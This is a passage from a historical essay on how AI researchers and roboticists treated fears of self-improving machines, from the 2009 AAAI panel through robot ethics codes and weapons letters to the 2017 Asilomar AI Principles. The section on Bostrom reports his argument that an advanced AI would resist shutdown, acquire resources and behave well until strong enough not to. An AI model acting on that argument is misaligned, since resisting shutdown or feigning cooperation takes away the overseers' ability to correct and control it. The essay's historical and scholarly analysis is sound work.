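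Slate Star Codex collected other remarks by McAllester. He told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines able to design better versions of themselves were inevitable and would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his blog, he repeated McCarthy's estimate that human-level AI was five to five hundred years away. McCarthy had argued for waiting, but McAllester concluded that it would be prudent for researchers to start thinking about friendly AI. But he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, and thought they would be a good test bed for ways of keeping later machines friendly.

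So McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, disagreed with the panel's main public message. The chairs of the other two subgroups, Milind Tambe and David Waltz, were among the six members who presented the findings in Pasadena, but McAllester was not. Grosz did list "differences of opinion" about loss of control among the matters the field needed to address. In the interim report, only the word "overall" suggests these differences.

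### Privacy, malware and machines that seem to care

Tambe's subgroup was originally asked to examine the nature and timing of disruptive advances. In the interim report, its subject became "shorter-term challenges", and the chairs gave no dates for any advances. As early as 1972, Michie had polled computer scientists on when they expected human-level machines.

Its advice on nearer problems was more concrete than the first subgroup's. It recommended more research on using AI to protect privacy, for instance by letting services adapt to their users while learning less about them. It also wanted machines that could work alongside people, hand control back to them smoothly, and explain their own reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Horvitz later illustrated the handover problem with China Airlines flight 006, a jumbo jet that plunged thousands of metres over the Pacific in 1985 after its captain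 took over from the autopilot.

The subgroup also discussed deliberate misuse. Criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that analyses all the data it can get from a person's or an organisation's devices over a long period, then secretly does something damaging. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they knew of no attempts to do this. The panel still thought it wise to invest in security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

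The panel made this good precautionary argument about cleverer malware but not about self-improving machines, although nobody had seen an example of either. The members could easily picture the steps from the computer viruses of 2009 to such malware, but they probably could not picture the steps to an intelligence explosion. That is a reason to study the explosion further, as the minority wanted, but a poor reason to reassure the public.

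Waltz's subgroup, which covered ethics and law, asked whether existing law could assign liability when an autonomous or partly autonomous system causes damage that nobody foresaw. It also discussed machines that imitate emotion, and how living with systems that appear to care but feel nothing might affect people. Its members saw value in bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which partly answers Wallach and Allen, although it came after the meeting.

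None of the three subgroups produced guidelines for researchers. The first was called "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines" in the announcement, but by August "Guidelines" had been dropped from its title.

### The chairs' comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also wanted to evoke the sense of social responsibility of the biologists who met there in 1975, and hoped to write a report that scientists and the public would find as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report.

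They thought the likeness ended there, because AI had no moratorium and no sudden breakthrough, only "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that disappointed its own researchers. They did see some acceleration in practical applications, and noted that software toolkits were giving developers outside research access to sophisticated methods. Some panelists thought the urgency was among non-experts, and the chairs cited as an example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film based on it.

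A few years later, Selman gave a franker account in his slides, recalling that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panel members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". His description of where the warnings came from was mostly right for 2008 but less true of the longer history, since Good had worked on early neural networks and McCarthy had founded much of the field.

He also gave a better reason for treating the two fields differently. The biologists' experiments carried immediate risks to the researchers and the population, and physical containment dealt with much of that risk. Ideas in computer science could not be physically contained. Selman thought that AI researchers might agree to ban a particular product, such as lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and self-driving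 cars need much of the same autonomy as drones.

A moratorium would have made little sense in 2009, when AI researchers had no particular work to stop. The chairs' remarks about hazard and pace are less convincing. The danger in 1974 was also hypothetical. Slow progress in AI is evidence that powerful machines are a long way off, but it is little evidence of how fast progress would be once machines could design machines.

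In urging restraint, the panel went no further than proposing a research agenda. It did not give up any work or ask anyone else to.

### Front-page news

News of the panel reached the public before its interim report did. The *New York Times* ran a front-page story, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", on 26 July 2009. *New Scientist* followed a day later with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* also lists among the coverage.

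Fortnow wrote that the *Times* article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". Its headline fairly summarized McAllester's opinion but not the panel's. In the interim report, the chairs described "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about the influence of AI and general doubt that machines would escape control. The panel's members had wanted to calm the public, but coverage of their work put the idea of runaway machines on a front page. The interim report, which might have corrected that impression, came out the following month.

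Grosz told an audience in 2015 that communication with the media and the public "requires thought and care". In his 2014 essay, Horvitz asked whether anxiety about losing control might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research" that would otherwise help people. He listed such a halt among the dangers of public misunderstanding, whereas Berg had regarded a halt as a way to buy time. Horvitz also argued that people were already dying because of delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars, and that the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised.

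### The reasons for the panel's comfort

The subgroup on control had recommended that scientists explain why they felt comfortable, but Horvitz and Selman did not do so in the interim report. They did not say which step of Good's argument the members rejected. Their remark about disappointing progress came closest to a reason, but they offered it to explain why the meeting differed from the one in 1975.

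Readers who looked for a fuller justification could not find one, and one wrote to McAllester to ask whether anybody had since shared the rationale. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction in the next few decades. He added that he was trying as hard as he could to make one happen.

Horvitz, who had built virtual receptionists, said in a radio interview that thinking one of them might lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. The comparison is persuasive for virtual receptionists, but Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at design, and the comparison leaves open what such a machine would do. Horvitz did not call the singularity ridiculous, and he said he had mixed feelings about it.

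The members may have had quite different reasons for their doubts. Fortnow, who was not on the panel, believed that the singularity would never come because no computer can match people's self-awareness and capacity for reasoning. This claim is much stronger than saying that progress is slow, and his readers attacked it at once. One compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought that nobody could synthesise organic compounds in a laboratory.

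Another reader tried to prove mathematically that Good's machine was impossible. If machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B, so B can do nothing that A could not have done itself. The same reader saw that this argument is flawed because it ignores time. A machine that runs a million times faster can finish tasks that the slower one would never complete in practice. A third reader asked why machines should be any better at improving themselves than people have been. If the panel had published arguments even this long, researchers could have tested them against later events.

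The interim report appeared again in 2012, in a book about the singularity, with two commentaries. Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, thought Horvitz and Selman's report reflected the field's disappointment that a breakthrough had not come. He thought one might still come fairly soon, and he mentioned deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as a promising area. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and work through the consequences, including how long people would have before they lost control of the machines' development and whether they could keep the technology away from adversaries. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

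Vernor Vinge was gentler, which is surprising given his 1993 prediction that the human era would soon end. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and he considered it the most important measure for securing a good outcome. He wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would work towards it, mostly for happy reasons.

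Arel's choice of deep learning turned out to be a good one. Selman later conceded that its success had surprised the field and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. In her 2015 summary, Grosz presented it as a panel finding that technical surprises such as deep learning might lead to a jump in capabilities. The interim report contains nothing of the kind, so she may have added the example in hindsight. At least three panel members, McAllester, Selman and Michael Wellman, later signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

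### The missing final report

The panel very probably never published a final report. In August 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote that it had not yet issued one, and the 2012 reprint contains the same sentence. In 2018 Grosz and Stone sent readers to AAAI's page on the panel for the findings, but in 2026 that page still linked only to the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.

Horvitz came to think that a single study could not easily deal with many of the panel's questions. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is to convene a new panel about every five years. The 2009 panel had been ready to tell the public that loss of control was unlikely, but Horvitz included it among the new study's possible topics and asked whether it could happen and how.

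The new study's first panel, which Stone chaired, reported in 2016 on how specialised AI might change life in North American cities by 2030. It did not take up the minority's request for a better definition of an intelligence explosion. In 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction".

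## Roboticists' codes of conduct and letters on weapons, 2004 to 2022

In 2004, roboticists began holding meetings on liability and other ethical questions, several years before the AAAI panel's subgroup on ethics and law discussed such questions. By 2022, they and their allies had produced a roadmap, a set of principles, three open letters and a manufacturers' pledge, nearly all of it about what people should or should not do with robots. They seldom mentioned machines that improve themselves, and when they did, they usually set the subject aside.

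### Sanremo and the European roadmap

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In January 2004 his association, Scuola di Robotica, held the First International Symposium on Roboethics at Villa Nobel in Sanremo. According to Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), two guests proposed ways to continue the work. Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, suggested a committee, which the society set up that year. Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), suggested a workshop.

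In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wanted roboticists to consider the ethics of their work early. He wrote that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of theirs only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", after which the public in many countries called for a halt or strict controls. He cited Bill Joy's article and a warning by the physicist and Nobel peace laureate Joseph Rotblat about thinking robots that replicate themselves without control. His list of problems for roboethics to study covered jobs, dependence on robot servants, health care, patents, war and terrorism, and legal responsibility, but not self-replicating robots.

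The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among the people at Sanremo. Some thought their work was purely technical and carried no moral responsibility. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions. The rest cared about long-term questions, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. The AAAI panel five years later used "long-term" to refer to machines more intelligent than people.

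Christensen's workshop met in Genoa in early 2006, and more than 50 people contributed to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). They looked only ten years ahead and set aside robot consciousness and free will as "premature". They examined the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, rather than any ethics that engineers might build into the machines. They described a robot that could match or even surpass human intelligence as one of the field's most ambitious aims, but did not ask what would happen if somebody achieved it.

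The contributors came closest to discussing loss of control when they wrote about robots that learn. A robot that learns from experience may do things its designers cannot predict, so they recommended that operators be able to limit its autonomy whenever they cannot guarantee correct behaviour. They also wanted robots to carry serial numbers and recorders like an aircraft's black box. This was good engineering advice, though Wiener had worried in 1960 about machines that act too fast for an operator to intervene. On military robots, they recommended public debate, critical thinking among the scientists involved and working groups on international rules, but they did not ask anyone to stop developing them.

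Five years later, Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011) surveyed the debate for the IEEE's robotics magazine in *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots*. They too chose to leave out the concern that people might create robots "capable of annihilating mankind", and referred interested readers to other authors.

### The UK principles of 2010

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, brought roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists together for a retreat. The group wrote five rules, which EPSRC put online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published in a journal. In short:

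1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable people, and users should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
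5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The first three rules correct Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Boden and colleagues objected that his laws treat robots as people, whereas the law should bind the humans who design and use them. To put the fifth rule into practice, they suggested a register of robots like the one for cars. They added seven messages to fellow roboticists, including a commitment to contact journalists who publish erroneous stories.

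Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who helped write the rules, explained their origins in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016). The funders, she wrote, feared that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they were worried about particular people who had been spreading fear of robots in the media. The academics had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines, and they worried instead that a company or government could exploit this by blaming a robot for harm the organization had caused.

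Bryson also explained why the group made an exception for national security. Most of those present wanted to rule out robots as weapons altogether, but armies already used them, and the group decided it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everybody knew to be false. It did delete a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves.

EPSRC funds research, as NIH does, but breaking the British rules did not put anyone's grants at risk. The group meant the rules as a "living document" to inform debate. They reached industry indirectly when the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson wanted them to become law but had not found a way to make that happen.

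### Objections to calling robots "just tools"

In April 2016 Britain's main AI society held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. According to *Ethical Principles of Robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017), the participants voted on fourteen proposed changes and adopted nine. They also agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process.

Several critics criticized individual rules. Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, opposed the national security exception on ethical and legal grounds. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that if robots cannot be responsible, as the second rule holds, then every robot that takes over a person's job removes a responsible agent, and that the group had not worked out the consequences.

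Tony Prescott, a roboticist at Sheffield who chaired the workshop, made the objection most relevant to self-improving machines. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) argued that the principles turn a fair description of most present robots into a claim about what all robots must be. Nobody has shown that machine intelligence must stop below the human level. He warned that people convinced that robots are only tools might fail to recognise the early signs of a "self-bootstrapping super-AI", and he thought an ethical approach called for more vigilance. Prescott was a director of a company that makes companion robots, so he had a commercial reason to dislike the word "tool", but this warning would not help sell them.

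Bryson answered in the comments under her essay that the rules were about the immediate present. She did not dispute the logic of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. But she thought he had misapplied it if he was waiting for some mystical new technology, since governments and corporations already posed the same problem.

Both of them have a point, because "robots are tools" combines a rule about liability with a claim about what machines can do. The rule can still work after a great deal of technical progress, since a court can hold a manufacturer responsible for a very clever machine, but the claim may turn out to be false. The rule also has a limit that the group did not discuss. It establishes whom an injured person can sue, but it would not help people regain control of a system they could no longer stop.

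### The weapons letters of 2015 and 2017

On 28 July 2015, at the international AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description. It excludes drones whose human pilots choose the targets, and cruise missiles.

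The signatories argued that such weapons were feasible within years and that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pressed ahead. They said that the weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They also feared that AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field, much as EPSRC had feared for robots.

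Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by the day after its announcement, including 14 current and past presidents of scientific societies in the two fields. Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other people. The signatories included Barbara Grosz, a member of the AAAI panel, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

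These researchers asked for binding law, which neither the biologists of 1975 nor the AAAI panel had done. But they would have given up little. By their own account, most AI researchers had "no interest in building AI weapons", and a ban on the weapons would not have restricted their research. Bart Selman had thought researchers might accept this kind of product ban.

Walsh organised a second letter in August 2017, this time signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. They included Elon Musk, Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Esben Østergaard of Universal Robots, a maker of industrial robot arms. They addressed the letter to the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had just set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The group's first meeting was due to open that week, but the UN had cancelled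 it because a few states had not paid their dues.

The Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017) presents the letter as a call for a ban. The letter itself, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not use the word "ban". In it, the founders implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The vaguer wording may have made the letter easier to sign. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first founder to sign, said he knew of no feature that makes a weapon fully autonomous and that an outsider could easily check. He preferred fail-safes that would show which person had authorised an attack. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had signed the 2015 letter, told the magazine that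 a ban would be hard to enforce and might leave countries that obeyed it exposed to those that did not.

Walsh said in the same article that in the short term he worried more about "stupid AI than smart AI". His fear, unlike Good's, was that armies would let machines make life-and-death decisions before the machines could comply with the laws of war.

The experts met in November 2017, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles that have no legal force. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty, and Russia and the United States have resisted a binding one. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but the experts began that year with only a draft text. Their mandate was to report to a review conference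 scheduled for that November on what an agreement might contain, without deciding whether it should be binding.

### The 2018 letter against "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them "electronic persons" liable for damage they caused. An early draft of the resolution also warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation. The final text mentioned this possibility only briefly.

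Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against the proposal. When she asked for signatures in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she said she had modelled it on "Elon Musk's" (Nevejans). By April 2018 the letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries, according to Gizmodo Australia. They included roboticists, lawyers, doctors and company heads, among them Noel Sharkey, the critic of the UK's first principle.

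The signatories told the Commission that creating electronic persons would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They feared it would let manufacturers escape liability. They also thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had shown "a superficial understanding" of their unpredictability and capacity to learn (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*).

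The signatories got what they wanted when the Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published that April. In 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The liability argument is strong and does not depend on how capable robots are, since the manufacturer of a more capable machine would have an even better reason to want somebody else to blame. The signatories weakened the argument by tying it to a judgement about the robots of 2018.

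### The manufacturers' pledge of 2022

In October 2021 a gun company showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade fair. The dog came from Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia. A year later six other companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Open Robotics of the United States, ANYbotics of Switzerland, Clearpath of Canada and Unitree of China.

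The six promised not to arm their mobile general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look for technical ways to make arming the robots harder. They asked governments to prohibit the misuse of such robots and asked other developers to make the same promise. They said they did not object to existing technologies that countries use to defend themselves.

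This was the only robotics statement in which the signatories restricted their own products. It probably lost them little business, since they sold mostly to industry and researchers and said that armed robots would damage public trust. The statement had no enforcement mechanism, and Ghost Robotics did not sign it. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers held an exercise in Cambodia with rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's, and Unitree denied selling to the military. If the dogs were Unitree's and the denial was true, somebody else bought and armed them, which a manufacturer's promise can do little to prevent. Boston Dynamics went on to support a Massachusetts bill against arming robots.

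### Rodney Brooks and the sceptical roboticists

Some roboticists wrote about self-improvement directly, and they disagreed. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University predicted in 1988 that robots would overtake people, and he welcomed it. Alan Winfield, who helped write the UK principles, argued in the *Observer* in 2014 that the danger depends on a long series of conditions. People would have to build a machine equal to a human, the machine would have to understand how it works, succeed in improving itself and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. He thought it improbable, though not impossible, that all of this would happen. But the conditions are not independent, because a machine that met the first three would be much harder to switch off.

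The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He does not claim that machine intelligence is impossible. In 2008 he wrote that he thought of the singularity as a period, not an event, in which people would deploy ever more capable systems in fits and starts. In 2014 he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He gave his reasons most fully in a 2017 essay, "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". Four of them bear on self-improvement:

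- People see a machine do one thing well and credit it with the general competence that a person who did the same thing would have. A program that can label a photograph of people playing frisbee may have no idea what a frisbee is.
- Exponential growth stops. The memory of an iPod grew quickly for several years and then levelled off, because customers had no use for more.
- Forecasters imagine that superintelligence arrives in a world that is otherwise unchanged. In practice people would first live with somewhat less intelligent machines and would adapt along the way.
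- New technology spreads slowly, especially where it involves hardware. Factories keep old equipment running for decades.

Brooks also complained that if a future technology is remote enough to seem like magic, no argument can refute claims about it. This is a fair criticism of some writing on superintelligence, and the minority on the AAAI panel had a similar concern when they asked for better definitions.

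His other reasons draw on a career spent getting machines to work in kitchens and warehouses, and they are most convincing about such machines. In 2025 he argued that the humanoid robots then attracting billions of dollars would not learn to use their hands well from video, because video contains no information about touch. But an AI system that improves AI software does not need hands, and a company can use a new model in its own laboratory without replacing any factory equipment. The frisbee example is also less convincing now that AI systems write so much code. His argument that people will adapt along the way is harder to dismiss. It is much the same as Brown and Duguid's answer to Joy, and it depends on the same assumption about the pace of change.

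No major robotics society appears to have issued a statement on self-improving AI in 2025 or 2026. The best-known principles that address it, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, came from a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute, which also hosted the weapons letters.

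## From the Puerto Rico meeting to the Asilomar AI Principles, 2014 to 2022

At least nine in ten of the people at the January 2017 meeting supported the Asilomar AI Principle on recursive self-improvement. Eight years earlier, at the same conference centre, most of the AAAI panel had doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming. Between the two meetings, AI had started to work much better, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow.

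### What changed after 2009

Bart Selman thought that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years of the panel. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning that relied on some other system to tell the machine what was around it, and for most purposes no such system existed. Selman said that even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, drove around "blind". Once computers could see and hear, researchers could put decades of older work to use.

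The best-known demonstration came in 2012, when a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto won a contest in labelling photographs. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Selman pointed out that the core ideas behind such networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took this as evidence for Hans Moravec's view that machine intelligence was limited mostly by hardware. He also noted that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale unprecedented in the field.

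He didn't think the problem was solved. Computers still couldn't reliably tell whether "it" meant the ball or the table in a sentence about a ball crashing through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". None of his reasons had much to do with machines designing machines. But the chairs of the 2009 panel had cited slow, disappointing progress to explain why AI was unlike recombinant DNA, and by 2014 they could no longer make that argument.

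Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He wrote Good's argument as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the amount of effort each further gain takes. People supply the effort at first, but once the system does most of the work itself, effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Step 4 of Good's argument had relied on an undefended assumption about how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom thought a transition lasting decades was less likely than a faster one, but he had no measurements of recalcitrance.

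He also argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a large philanthropic funder, calls the book the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI but does not endorse all of it. The book gave researchers a definition of an intelligence explosion to criticize or build on, the kind a minority of the 2009 panel had wanted.

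### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old when it gathered about 80 people in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both chairs of the AAAI panel, Selman and Eric Horvitz, served on the organising committee, along with Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind. The organisers kept the media out, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

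This time the guests included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute was by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wendell Wallach, who had complained about the guest list in 2009, also attended. Yudkowsky sat on a discussion panel with Vernor Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the three-hour session, which was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Selman said that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. He favoured building safeguards into AI systems, perhaps including separate programs to monitor them.

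The participants agreed on a call for research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 people had signed an open letter by 11 January, and the total later passed 11,000. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, among those who signed. The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and recommended more work towards that. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming any. They did not mention superintelligence, so people could sign without believing that an intelligence explosion was possible.

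The longer document that accompanied it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does discuss the subject. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued that the chance of machines surpassing people at most cognitive tasks did not need to be high to justify some research now, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

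Russell and colleagues also identified a technical obstacle peculiar to self-improving systems. If a machine may replace itself only with a successor it can prove safe, it must establish that whatever the successor proves is true, because the successor will act on its own proofs. If both machines use the same formal system, that system would have to prove its own reliability, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of sufficient power can prove its own consistency. The obvious way to check a long line of successors therefore fails at the first step. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle. The AAAI panel's interim report had recommended research on verification without mentioning it.

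Musk gave $10 million in response to the letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that in July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project. The average was about $190,000 a team, for up to three years. One project, at Yudkowsky's institute, dealt directly with superintelligent systems. Others were about learning human preferences by watching people, getting machines to explain their decisions, and keeping weapons under human control. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, received a grant to study how a learning system can recognize a situation it cannot handle.

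Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to accelerate and the next is to steer. He did not include slowing down, and neither did anyone else who drafted the 2015 documents. Researchers gave up nothing by signing them, and some received money. Still, a young scientist who wanted to work on controlling advanced AI could now point to a letter signed by the leaders of the field, which had not been possible in 2009.

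### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at Baidu, told a conference in California that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might become overpopulated one day, but nobody had landed there yet, so he saw no way to do anything useful about it.

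Russell replied that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending enormous sums to make machines more capable. A fairer comparison, he wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without any thought for what people would breathe, eat or drink when they arrived. This answers Ng's suggestion that the danger is too remote to matter, because people who intend to reach a place should ask what they will need there, but it doesn't answer Ng's doubt that anybody could do useful work so early. The Gödel problem is some evidence that they could, since it was a definite question that a researcher could work on in 2015. However, it concerned machines that reason by formal proof, unlike the neural networks that were then becoming dominant in the field.

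Horvitz, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, remained doubtful about an intelligence explosion and now gave a reason. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for many problems it seems to grow so fast that no machine could solve large cases. This is a better argument than the kite and the 747, but it proves less than it seems to, because the same limits apply to brains and do not cap ability anywhere near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies", and that nobody had examined the question formally.

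They urged computer scientists to keep studying loss of control even if the risk seemed very small and distant. But they considered five nearer problems more important: software bugs, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, awkward handovers between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wages. They treated many stories about runaway superintelligence as cases of machines taking instructions too literally, like the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, and said the problem was not new. Wiener had described it in 1960. They did not discuss his explanation of why speed makes it worse.

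Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study at Stanford was more dismissive. In his founding memo, Horvitz had said that anxieties about losing control needed an answer even if they were unwarranted. The first study panel had 17 members, including Rodney Brooks and Milind Tambe, who had led one of the AAAI panel's subgroups. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to soon, and that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel expected AI to advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique, making it easier for people to adapt. It also warned that public fear might slow AI's development or drive it underground, and so hold up work on safety.

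The panel offered little support for "probably even possible", which is a much stronger claim than "not imminent". Grosz and Stone explained that the members had deliberately given little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, to produce a balanced assessment. The balance therefore depended partly on which views they discounted. A critic in HuffPost thought the report's most important message to the public was "don't be afraid!"

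The panel also based its forecast on its claim that each AI application needs "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That was a fair description of the field in 2016, but it soon became outdated.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute held its second large meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. About 150 people came, according to IIIM (2017), an Icelandic research institute whose director attended. Other attendees included Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company.

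The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles came about. The organisers collected opinions from earlier reports on how to manage AI and condensed them into a draft list. They surveyed the invited guests about the list and revised it heavily before the meeting. There, small groups discussed the principles, proposed new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

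Berg was able to pass the biologists' statement in 1975 despite objections from Watson and Cohen, but under the 90% rule any 16 or so people at Asilomar could block an AI principle. Such a rule favours wording that people with opposed views can interpret in their own way. The computer scientist Dan Weld, for instance, signed the principles but was bothered by number 19, which advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. He agreed with it as a scientist, but thought it hinted that superhuman machines were coming very soon and distracted people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher, liked the same principle because cryptographers also plan for the worst case.

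Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way "that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

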